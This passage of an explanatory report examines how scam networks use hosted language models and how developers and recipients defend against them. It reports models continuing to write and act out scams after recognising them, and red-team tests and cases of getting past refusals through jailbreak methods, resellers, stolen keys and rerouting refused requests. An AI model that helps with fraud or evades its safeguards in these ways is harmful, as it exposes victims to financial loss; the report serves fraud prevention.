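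Even an accurate figure for the share of phishing emails written by language models would be a poor measure of harm. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by the security firm Barracuda Networks in which spear phishing made up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. If language models wrote all of those spear phishing emails and no others, their share would be only 0.1 per cent.

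### How scam networks use ChatGPT

Developers' records avoid the detection problem because developers can see the requests. OpenAI's October 2025 findings cover networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of these networks added AI to their existing methods, mainly for simple tasks such as translation.

A few used it more ambitiously. One Cambodian network invited people into WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts discussed their investments. One account played an expert and the others played investors with varying confidence. The scammers had written the entire conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. When WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming the bans on false reports by a competitor. A Nigerian operation asked how to target social media advertisements at wealthy people in Latin America and get round the platforms'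 restrictions.

A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, including scheduling, accounting, and assigning desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators asked what criminal penalties they might face. Such office work could help a criminal business grow without making its messages more convincing, so studies of click rates or persuasion would not measure it.

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to commit them. This compares how often each use occurs, which is a poor guide to how much harm the model prevents or causes. One scammer's request may produce a message for hundreds of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text may already have decided not to pay. OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises.

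### Why uplift is hard to measure

To calculate uplift, researchers would need to know how much the same offenders would have stolen without the model. Victims can't provide that number. Ruth knows what she paid Daniel, but she can't tell whether he wrote his messages himself, had a model translate them or copied them from a playbook.

A developer can see the messages scammers draft with its model but usually can't see the payments. OpenAI doesn't know the total losses caused by the Poipet network, and it would have no record of messages the network wrote with another company's model. Its investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, so it might have missed the network if it had relied on its own records. WhatsApp can see which accounts contact whom, and the banks can see the transfers. Nobody can calculate the model's effect without combining these records.

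Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have more reason to write up a flirtatious chatbot receptionist than another gang using a model to translate its greetings. Published cases therefore probably make criminals' use of AI look more inventive than it is. OpenAI partly corrects for this by saying that most requests were mundane. Neither kind of case shows what share of all scammers use a model.

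Changes in total losses don't isolate the effect either. Between 2024 and 2025, complaints to IC3 about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48 per cent and losses by 25 per cent, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16 per cent. Cheaper conversations would produce this pattern, because scammers could profit from pursuing smaller sums. But it would also appear if more people with small losses had reported them.

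Adding up what each gang gains from AI could overstate the additional harm, even if each gain is measured reliably. Herley notes that criminals compete for the same victims. If a model helps Daniel's gang reach Ruth before another gang does, his gang earns more, but Ruth may lose no more than she would have anyway.

Banning a scam network from ChatGPT could serve as a natural experiment. OpenAI, WhatsApp and the banks could compare how many people the network contacted, and how much money it received, in the weeks before and after the ban, with similar networks that kept their access as a control group. But WhatsApp would have to leave the network's accounts open for some time after the ban, and people would lose money in the meantime. The network might also switch to an open-weight model within a day, and the experiment would then measure only how much more it gains from ChatGPT than from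 that model.

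## What AI developers do to prevent it, and how well it works

An AI company must recognise a scam network before it can ban it. Suppose Daniel's operator opens an account with a hosted model and asks it to translate a Chinese message to Ruth into warm, natural English. The company has several chances to stop him, from the rules he accepts when he signs up to an investigation months later. At most of these points it has little evidence of a scam, because the message only asks how Ruth's sister is.

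### Rules and account checks

A usage policy sets out what customers may do. Anthropic's policy forbids using its services to produce scams or phishing, the company told Reuters for an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. A policy won't stop someone who intends to break it, but it gives the company grounds to close their account. It also makes the limits clear to legitimate businesses, such as a dating service tempted to fill its app with invented members.

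The company can also compare a new customer's email address, payment details and location with those of people it has already banned. That may catch a returning offender, but it doesn't show what a new customer intends to write, and it fails when the offender uses somebody else's access. Anthropic found that the studio behind the dating apps went through resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on. In another case, a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using a stolen access key that belonged to a genuine customer, so a check on the account holder would have found nothing wrong.

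### Filters, refusals and the problem of intent

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that chatbots generally handle a request in three steps. Filters check the request, the model writes a reply, and more filters check the reply before the user receives it. The company trains the model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Willner called the defences against fraud "deeply imperfect" because they often reject legitimate requests and let illegitimate ones through.

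Filters work best when the wording itself is harmful, as in a threatening tax demand. A friendly chat contains no such wording, and the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. The model has more information than a filter that checks one message at a time, because it also receives the earlier conversation and any standing instructions. But it has no other information about the user, and a fraudster's request may be identical to an honest one.

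| Request | Honest user | Fraudster | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a customer to pay an invoice into a new account | A supplier that has changed banks | Someone posing as the supplier | Who owns the account |
| Translate an affectionate message | Half of a couple with no shared language | A worker in a scam compound | How many other people he is courting |
| Play a flirtatious character | A companion app whose users know it is a machine | A dating app that promises real people | The app's advertisements |
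| Write to a grandparent asking for money | A grandchild in trouble | A stranger | Who sends the message |

The request contains none of the facts in the last column. Heiding and Lermen (2025) argue in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that software that screens incoming mail has the same problem, because it is generally impossible to judge a message's intention from its content alone.

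Training models to refuse harmful requests works mainly against people who reveal what they are doing. Anthropic describes an operator in Iran who used Claude to build fake login pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when no single session revealed the operator's purpose.

### Phishing emails for 108 older volunteers

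Heiding and Lermen tested refusals by sending 40 requests to each of six models. Some requests openly asked for phishing aimed at older people, some mentioned no crime, and the rest used common methods for getting past a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied at least 70 per cent of the time with one or more of the four kinds of request.

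The test used only ten requests of each kind, so 70 per cent means seven out of ten, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 89 per cent. It can separate the most cautious models from the least cautious, but it cannot rank them finely. Another model graded the replies and counted an email as compliance even if it came with a warning that it was for educational purposes.

Some of what Heiding and Lermen count as failure happens because a model can't tell from a request whether the user is honest. One of their requests was for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly. A model that refused it would also refuse real grandchildren, so a developer could not get a perfect score on this test without making the model worse for honest users.

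The Reuters reporters, who worked with Heiding on the project, found that chatbots were also inconsistent and could refuse a request in one session, then fulfil it in another a few minutes later. Gemini refused one reporter and helped a colleague with a similar request on the same day. Google said it had added safeguards after Reuters told it what Gemini had written.

To test whether such emails would work, the researchers sent some to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer received between one and three emails, and 12 people (11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 18 per cent) clicked on a link. The paper describes these people as "compromised", but the link led to a page explaining the study and nobody lost any money.

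The news report also cites Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees, and 5.8 per cent of those emails succeeded. The chatbots' 268 emails drew 12 clicks, a rate of 4.5 per cent. The 11 per cent figure is a share of people rather than emails, so it can't be compared directly with Proofpoint's.

The volunteers received no human-written emails for comparison. The chatbots' results also depended partly on the reporters, who generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have been unusually careful, since they knew they were in a study about emails. They may equally have been more willing to open whatever arrived. Eight of the 12 clicks were on emails by Meta AI, but with so few emails, a more appealing pretext could explain that. The experiment shows that chatbots with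 safeguards will write phishing emails that some older people click on, but it did not test whether those emails work better than the ones scammers already send.

### Scams that models act out

A model has to fail to refuse only once to write a scam email, but to run a whole scam it has to keep complying as the purpose becomes clearer. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,648 scam conversations in English and Chinese. Each of eight models played both scammer and target, paired with every other model and with itself. The conversations covered ten kinds of fraud, including fake investments, romance scams and police impersonation. Each lasted at most ten turns, and two people checked how it ended.

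| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer reached its goal | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The target identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Yuan and colleagues found that models' safety limits caused most of the breakdowns. These conversations lasted fewer than three turns on average, so the safeguards seem to have reacted mainly to how a conversation opened. The models showed little sign of becoming more likely to stop as evidence of fraud built up.

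Language made a large difference for some models. When GLM-4.6 played the scammer, 52.6 per cent of conversations broke down in Chinese and 4.0 per cent in English. The pattern was reversed for ERNIE 4.0, with 22.2 per cent in Chinese and 40.1 per cent in English. A developer that tests its safeguards in one language may therefore misjudge how well they work in another. This is a serious gap because so many scam networks work across languages.

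Yuan and colleagues point out that the success rates do not measure how many people would fall for these scams. Every target was a model, and one conversation counted as a success even though the target had only agreed to make a small test deposit. The scenarios were fictional and contained no real account details, so a model that took part might not help a real scammer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful scammer in English, with a success rate of 14.5 per cent. As a target, it also identified more scams than any other model, in 61.3 per cent of English conversations and 69.3 per cent of Chinese ones. Its ability to recognise scams evidently did not stop it from running them. The models behind Squire's furniture sellers and the dating-app personas also sometimes recognised a problem as they reasoned and carried on anyway. Better recognition will not help much unless developers also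 train models to act on it.

OpenAI's GPT models are missing from the results because they refused at the first turn every time. The totals therefore cover only models that took part, and would look better with the GPT models included. But a model that refuses to act out a scam may still write a single scam email. According to Carrier Management, Reuters had little trouble getting phishing emails from GPT-5.

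### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish test results with each major model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests. The rate was 99.53 per cent in Anthropic's own chat app and 94.67 per cent for requests sent without a system prompt through the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the model. The previous version, Fable 5, scored slightly higher through the API, at 96.94 per cent, so newer models are not always better at this.

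A small difference in these rates can matter a great deal to someone who sends many requests. If each request has the same independent chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 20 requests is

1 − 0.9467²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent through the API, and

1 − 0.9953²⁰ ≈ 9 per cent in the chat app.

The lower score is more relevant to an offender who builds his own dating personas, because he would use the API and write his own system prompt. But Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring it adds for real customers, and it graded the answers strictly. The scores are also averages over 16 policy areas, so they do not show how the model handles fraud. On the API, the model scored lower than Opus 5, another recent model, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs.

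The part of the card closest to fraud covers influence operations, in which networks of invented people push a political message. Anthropic's testers ran ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, with a simulated user who gradually revealed that the campaign was deceptive. The model helped with ordinary campaign writing but declined to produce the posting schedules and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Across all subjects, the reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both weaknesses would help a scammer who spends weeks on small talk before pitching a gold investment.

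In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did when asked to commit fraud as an agent. It also reports progress on cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, which is progress that fraud prevention needs. A comparison with an older model does not show how many fraudulent requests still succeed.

### What refusing too much costs

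A developer could stop more scams by refusing every request that resembles one, but it would also turn away many honest users, such as clerks sending payment reminders, charities writing to donors and banks training staff with sample phishing messages. The largest group might be potential victims asking whether a message is a scam. Based on OpenAI's estimate of how people use ChatGPT, a filter that blocked every message containing scam-like text could turn away up to three potential victims for every scammer.

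Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the chat app and none through the API. These low rates suggest that Anthropic has avoided blanket refusals but, as a result, lets through requests whose harmful purpose is hidden.

In biology, Anthropic at first accepted more false alarms in exchange for tighter safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with cautious filters that would sometimes catch harmless questions. The filters took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and passed the question to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Passing requests to a weaker model makes sense when the danger lies in rare expertise, but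 it would do little against romance-baiting, because a weaker model can also write friendly, personal messages.

Companies also lose customers if their models refuse too many requests. "Whoever has the least restrictive policies, that's an advantage for getting traffic," Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters.

### Finding the network behind the messages

Developers can detect some frauds only by comparing many accounts. A single flirtatious persona may belong to a companion app, but thousands of personas that follow the same stages and deny being automated are much harder to explain as legitimate. Shared technical traces can also connect accounts. Anthropic linked one account to a banned group because its operators logged in through the same intermediary servers as the group. These comparisons don't require judging whether any particular message is fraudulent.

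It works less well against a lone scammer who has only a few conversations and looks like any other user. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their content, and offenders have reached Claude through such customers. Even with full records of conversations, a developer would not see the scam's advertisements or payments.

Investigators examine suspicious accounts and may close them, usually after some harm has been done. In the extortion case, Anthropic issued its bans after the offender had targeted at least 17 organisations. A banned offender may also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and later set the platform up to send other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. A scam network could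 do the same, since nothing about these methods is specific to biology.

Bans can still make fraud less profitable. If writing a reply costs c, replacing a banned account costs K and an account lasts for n replies, the average cost of a reply is

c + K/n.

In the earlier example, a victim pays $2,000 and a model follows up a reply for $0.20. If a new account costs the gang $100 and lasts for 1,000 replies, the cost per reply rises to $0.30. If the company closes the account after 50 replies, the cost rises to $2.20, and a target is worth pursuing only if the chance of payment is above 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent without bans. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the number of bans.

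Companies can improve their chances of stopping misuse by sharing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that offenders may use different models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies and a third to edit pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided detection in their stores. It also shares intelligence with authorities when it considers this appropriate.

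Heiding and Lermen object that such efforts are voluntary and vary from company to company. They want the law to require developers to look for misuse and disrupt it. A legal duty would matter most for companies that do little now, but it would also put more private conversations under surveillance.

### Four proposals

Chawla and colleagues recommended in 2021 that negotiating systems disclose what they are. A developer could train a model to admit that it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks, whatever the customer's instructions. This would have given users of the dating apps a simple test, because the apps' personas were instructed never to admit it. The rule would have little effect on honest companion apps, because their users already know they are talking to an AI. But it helps only if the victim asks and the model's answer reaches her unedited. Daniel's operator uses the model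 as a translator, so if Ruth asks whether Daniel is a real person, the operator can truthfully say yes.

Monitoring whole conversations would address the weakness of filters that judge one message at a time, because it could detect that weeks of affection had turned into talk of a trading platform. Developers already receive much of the necessary text, because the offender's program has to send the model a summary or the earlier messages with each request. They may be able to follow a scam further than a dating site can. In more than 80 per cent of the simulated conversations that Yuan and colleagues classified, the scammer tried to move the target to another channel, as the instructions for at least one type of scam suggested. A dating site would not receive messages sent after such a move, but the developer would if the same model were still writing them.

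Software would also examine the intimate conversations of honest people, and human reviewers would have to read some of them, since a real couple may also discuss money. A developer could limit this intrusion by monitoring only accounts that talk to many different people, which would exclude most couples but still cover a scam compound.

Identity checks for heavy users would raise the cost of replacing a banned account (K in the formula above). The dating-app studio spread its work over many throwaway accounts and would otherwise have crossed any sensible threshold for heavy use, so the checks would depend on first working out which accounts belong together. Resellers would also have to identify their own customers. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents, would be safer if the rule applied only to very heavy use.

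Staged access means giving the most capable or least restricted models only to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Anthropic's investigators concluded from their biology cases that filters alone cannot prevent harmful uses and still allow beneficial ones when the user's intent is hidden, and that giving access to trusted users is safer.

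Intent is just as hard to detect in fraud, but the skills fraud requires are far more common. No developer could make people apply for permission to translate a letter or chat about their day, and small models already write phishing emails that work. Staged access could still be useful for narrower abilities, such as copying a particular person's voice or running thousands of personas at once. It also limits the break-ins that let offenders send messages from other people's email accounts.

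### The open-weight objection

All of these measures depend on the developer running the model, so an offender can avoid them by running an open-weight model himself. He can also retrain it to stop refusing, and models retrained this way gave the most help with fraud in the tests by Mai and colleagues. Small open-weight models were also enough to nearly double clicks in Braunschweig. One could conclude that safeguards on hosted models mainly inconvenience honest users, while serious criminals go elsewhere.

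Offenders' own behaviour is the best evidence that free models serve them less well than hosted ones. Scam networks in Cambodia and Myanmar kept using ChatGPT, and three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had used it routinely in the compounds. The dating-app studio used resellers and replaced accounts so that it could keep using Claude. Hosted models also spare offenders the work of buying and maintaining computers, but they leave records that investigators can use to warn other companies and the police.

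But this reply shows only that hosted models are better or more convenient for these groups, not how much fraud a ban prevents. Suppose a gang steals $100,000 a month without a model, $150,000 with an open-weight model and $160,000 with a hosted one. If a ban makes the gang switch to the open-weight model, its victims lose $10,000 less a month. They lose $60,000 less only if nobody in the gang can set up the open-weight model. The benefit of safeguards on hosted models will therefore shrink as open-weight models improve and become easier to run.

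Some offenders run open-weight models on rented servers, and a company that offers such a model as a service can monitor its customers much as the original developer would. If a gang runs the model on its own machines, neither the developer nor a hosting company can monitor its use. Only the recipients and the messaging services, phone companies and banks that the scam passes through can then notice it.

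## Protecting the people who receive the messages

Whichever model an offender uses, he still has to get a message to Ruth, convince her and move her money through a bank. Other people can intervene at each of these steps. The most dependable defences apply when she is about to log in or pay, because they work even if she believes the message.

### Before the message arrives

The system in the Braunschweig experiment found facts about each person by searching the web for their email address. An employer can make this harder by keeping staff addresses off pages that describe people's work and interests, for instance by using a contact form. Universities and public bodies can't hide their employees' names and roles altogether, so Czybik and colleagues recommend publishing fewer unnecessary details.

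Removing only some personal information from the web may not help, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least. Cutting a long web page to a few facts might make it easier for the model to use. Removing everything that a search for the address can find probably helps more, although an offender who already knows Ruth's name can still look up her choir.

Receiving mail systems can also use three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to check that a message came unaltered from an authorised server (Rozema and Davis, 2025, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*). SPF lets the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM has those servers add a digital signature that no longer matches if someone changes the message. DMARC lets the owner ask other systems to reject mail that fails these checks.

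If Ruth's dental practice sets up email authentication, an outsider will struggle to send her an invoice from the owner's exact address. But authentication only confirms the domain a message came from, not whether the sender is honest. The outsider can register a domain that differs by one letter, and his mail will pass because he is authorised to send from it. Mail from a hijacked account also passes, as does anything Daniel sends from an ordinary account in his invented name.

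### Clumsy wording and machine-written text

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) notes that people used to spot many phishing emails by their poor grammar, spelling mistakes and odd formatting. A language model can write emails without these errors in any major language at almost no cost. Honest colleagues also make typing errors, so a well-written email may now be no safer than one with mistakes.

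Readers then have to rely on other clues, which a model can also supply. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had people rate 35 model-written emails, the more personal ones seemed less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49), and so did those with a more credible sender (−0.44).

Older filters have a similar weakness. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites a test in which filters such as Gmail's became much less accurate after a language model reworded the phishing emails. It also cites a study in which detectors trained on old email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on model-written messages.

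Blocking text that seems machine-written would stop some honest messages and let some fraud through, because both honest people and scammers may or may not use models. A clerk may use a model to polish a genuine payment reminder, while a worker in a scam compound may copy from a playbook that a person wrote. Suppose models write half of all honest email and 90 per cent of fraudulent email. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag half of the honest email and miss a tenth of the fraud.

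Existing detectors are unreliable on human writing that a model has lightly polished, according to *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025). *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that some detectors often flag human text that follows a formula. They may therefore flag genuine invoices and bank notices, which are highly formulaic.

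### How often a filter's alarms are right

A filter can instead judge what a message asks for and where its links lead. Toth and colleagues had two models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. The set contained 3,300 real emails and six rewritten versions of each. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the subject and text, it passed 33 phishing emails as valid and flagged 398 valid emails as phishing. When it was also given the sender's address, links and attachment names, it passed 13 and wrongly flagged 215.

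These are counts rather than rates, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that each class made up about a third of the emails. With the extra information, Gemini therefore let through about 0.2 per cent of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the valid ones. The open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B was more lenient. Working from the text alone, it wrongly flagged only 29 valid emails but let through 1,190 phishing emails.

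The sender's address probably helps less in practice than it did in the test, because the rewritten phishing emails all had invented or lookalike domains and none came from hijacked accounts.

A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent sounds low, but it is a serious problem because fraud makes up such a small share of messages. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a filter catches 95 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are fraudulent and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The chance that an alarm is right is

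(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 per cent. If the filter wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest messages, as Gemini did, only about 3 per cent of its alarms would be right.

Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the filter deletes every message it flags, Ruth's practice loses more than ten honest messages for each fraud it stops. If an alarm only prompts someone to ring the supplier, the practice makes 11 or 12 short phone calls per fraud, a small burden compared with paying a false invoice. A much larger share of alarms would also be right if the filter examined only requests to pay into a new account. If 1 in 20 of those requests were fraudulent, the share would be 83 per cent.

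### What awareness training achieves

When a filter lets a message through, the recipient has to judge it. Many employers try to improve that judgement with a yearly course and with test emails that lead anyone who clicks to a training page.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, to five groups and followed them through eight monthly test emails. People who clicked saw some form of training page in four groups and only an error message in the control group.

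The trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. In the first month, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked at least once, and by the end of the eight months 56 per cent had done so. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between clicking and how recently someone had taken the yearly course.

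One likely reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. People who completed a static page showed no such reduction, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped. But finishing the lesson meant answering every question, while the static page only had a button at the bottom, so the people who finished the lesson may also have been more careful to begin with.

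Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training on clicking or reporting among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. But only 462 of them were in the untrained group, which weakens the evidence against training. If about 10 per cent of that group clicked, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its click rate would extend 2.7 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 1.7 points. There is better evidence that adding interactive exercises to a lecture course achieved little, because about 6,000 people took each version.

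They also found that employees clicked on 15.0 per cent of the phishing emails that were hard to recognise, compared with 7.0 per cent of the easy ones. Using a scale from NIST, they rated an email as hard if it contained few visible errors and fitted the recipient's work. This matters for personalised phishing because a model that has a few accurate facts about someone can routinely produce hard emails.

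Training pages may even backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 test campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who had not. Much of that gap exists because some people are more likely to click in general. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that people may grow bolder when a click has no bad consequences.

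The effect depended on what the page said. Pages that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed it, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. These campaigns predate the wide use of chatbots, and models can now leave out many of the signs that such pages teach. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that, in the university study by Bethany and colleagues, people caught by earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to model-written phishing, even after training.

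Employers would probably do better to teach staff a fixed response than how to recognise a fake message. "Ring the supplier before changing an account number" is useful advice however well the email is written. A mention of Ruth's choir or her colleague shows only that the sender knows about them.

Early reports can also protect colleagues. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 per cent of their combinations of email and training group, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. This protection works best when everyone receives the same message, because otherwise the security team has to find something the messages share, such as a link. Employers also depend heavily on habitual reporters, and an email written only for Ruth may never reach one. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, people who had reported one test reported the next 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per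 cent for everyone else.

### Warnings during a call or chat

An advance warning can help if people remember it at the right moment, as it did in Figueiredo and colleagues' role-play with AI callers. Software can also warn people while the scam is under way. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes ScamGPT-J, a tool that predicts what a scammer would say next and alerts the user when a conversation follows that pattern.

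This is well suited to calls from false police officers, who tend to make an accusation, demand secrecy and then ask for payment. It is harder to use against Daniel, whose first weeks of messages look like an ordinary friendship. He may also move the conversation to an app that the software can't monitor, or tell Ruth to expect the warning because "banks don't like gold". The software would also have to read private conversations, and frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore it.

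### Checks that don't depend on the message

A victim can be completely convinced and still avoid a loss if she has to pass a check that the offender doesn't control.

| Check | What it can stop | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number known from elsewhere | False officials, and invoices from a fake or hijacked account | Daniel, whose only number is the one he gave |
| A family code word | A cloned voice that claims to be a relative in trouble | Strangers, and anyone who has learned the word |
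| Approval by two people | A false invoice that deceives one employee | Cases where both rely on the same email |
| A delay before payment | Scams that depend on panic or on keeping the victim on the phone | A victim who still believes the story after the wait |
| Phishing-resistant login | Fake pages that collect passwords and login codes | Payments that the victim makes herself |

*Calling back* works because an offender can fake the number on Ruth's screen but usually can't redirect the calls she makes. If she hangs up and dials the police force's published number, she reaches the real police. The FBI advises people to use official, publicly available contact details and never the ones a caller provides. For an emailed invoice, Ruth should take the supplier's number from an old contract or her own records, not from the email. The check works even if the email came from the supplier's real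 account. Calling back can't establish that Daniel is honest, because she has no independent record of him.

A *code word* helps when a relative seems to be calling from an unfamiliar phone. The family should choose it in person, since an offender who has hijacked a mailbox could search old messages for it. They should also agree to hang up and ring the relative's usual number if the caller claims to be too upset to remember the word.

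*Approval by two people* protects a business only if the second person makes a separate check. Suppose each of two employees would miss a false invoice one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if they judge it independently, but one time in ten if the second approves whatever the first has signed. The second person should therefore ring the supplier or compare the account number with earlier payments, instead of rereading the email. The rule must also apply to the owner, or an impostor can pose as the owner and waive it.

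A *delay* gives the victim time away from the scammer. A fake detective may be able to keep Ruth on the phone for three hours, but he would find it much harder to stop her from speaking to anyone else for a whole day. In romance-baiting, a day's delay may not help, because she has believed Daniel for weeks. Requiring a friend or relative to approve large transfers as well would help more, since that person has no affection for Daniel. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, so banks have reason to reserve them for large sums and new recipients.

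*Phishing-resistant login* replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on a phone, a computer or a small hardware device. When Ruth logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and her device signs it with a key tied to that site's address. A lookalike page has a different address, so the device won't produce a signature that the real site accepts. A code sent by text message gives weaker protection, because Ruth can type it into the lookalike page and the offender can use it on the real site seconds later.

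Ho and colleagues think hardware login keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may be a better investment than training, although both can be awkward to use. Both make mailboxes harder to hijack, which also protects the people who would have received messages from a hijacked mailbox. They also close off one route to the private files an extortionist needs. Once he has those files, none of the checks in the table helps much, because he can carry out his threat.

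Some people will still make mistakes, so Czybik and colleagues also recommend limiting what a single account can access. If Ruth's login gives access to the accounting software but not the patients' records, an offender who steals it has less to sell or threaten to publish.

### Chatbots that talk to scammers

Defenders can also use language models to pose as victims and collect information about scammers. *The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes LURE, a system that used GPT-4 to pose as a customer of people selling explicit video chats on Telegram. The researchers say recordings of such chats can be used for blackmail. LURE searched 98 groups and channels, found 120 suspected sellers and confirmed 53 as active. It asked about prices and tried to obtain a payment method.

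Of the 53 sellers, 30 (56.6 per cent) gave at least one payment method, 8 broke off the conversation and 15 never replied. The success rate among the 38 who replied was 79 per cent. The sellers disclosed 62 payment details, many of them inside images, which LURE read with text-recognition software.

Yao and colleagues interpret the 30 successes as cases in which the model passed for a person. The evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody asked the sellers whether they thought they were talking to a person, and a seller may send payment details to anyone who asks the price. The conversations were also short, with a median of three rounds. LURE shows that a model can collect payment details from sellers who want to be paid, which is easier than deceiving a suspicious scammer for weeks.

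Siadati and colleagues studied a larger system that, over five months, wrote to 2,638 addresses that had sent scam emails. Of these, 48.7 per cent replied. The researchers report that scammers disclosed financial information, such as the bank accounts of money mules, at a rate of about 32 per cent. If that rate covers only conversations with a reply, about 410 conversations produced such information. Conversations with a reply averaged 13 messages over 11 days, which would take people a great deal of time without a model.

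These payment details could do more damage to scammers than wasting their time, because even a gang that automates its replies needs somewhere to receive the money. The company running the email system passed what it learned to financial institutions and the authorities, who could investigate the accounts. Yao and colleagues deleted their data and shared none of it with third parties, which protected the sellers' privacy but meant that no bank or police force could act on the payment details.

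In both systems, a person reviewed every message before it was sent, which is partly why Yao and colleagues limited their study to about 50 conversations. They got approval from an ethics board and advice from a law professor, and they bought nothing and kept no photographs. But the sellers never agreed to take part in research, and some may have been offering a real service, which the researchers describe as a legal grey area in many countries. The choice of targets was better justified for the email system, because its addresses came from inboxes set up to attract scams and from other projects that engage scammers.

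Yao and colleagues ultimately want to flood criminal networks with chatbots so that scammers waste their time on people who don't exist. At that scale, nobody could review every message, and a mistake in choosing targets could expose many innocent people to deception. The people typing for the scammers are also at risk, since a captive worker who spends a week courting a chatbot may be punished for it. Banks would need to be careful with any account details the chatbots collect, since a scammer who suspects a trap could name an innocent person's account.

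## Laws on impersonation and on who bears the loss

Daniel commits a crime whether he writes to Ruth himself or has a model do it, because the relevant offences don't depend on who or what composed the words. In the United States, the wire fraud statute covers schemes to get money by lying in electronic communications and carries up to 20 years in prison. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for making a dishonest false statement for gain, even if nobody believes it. Extortion and posing as a US federal officer to obtain money are also crimes.

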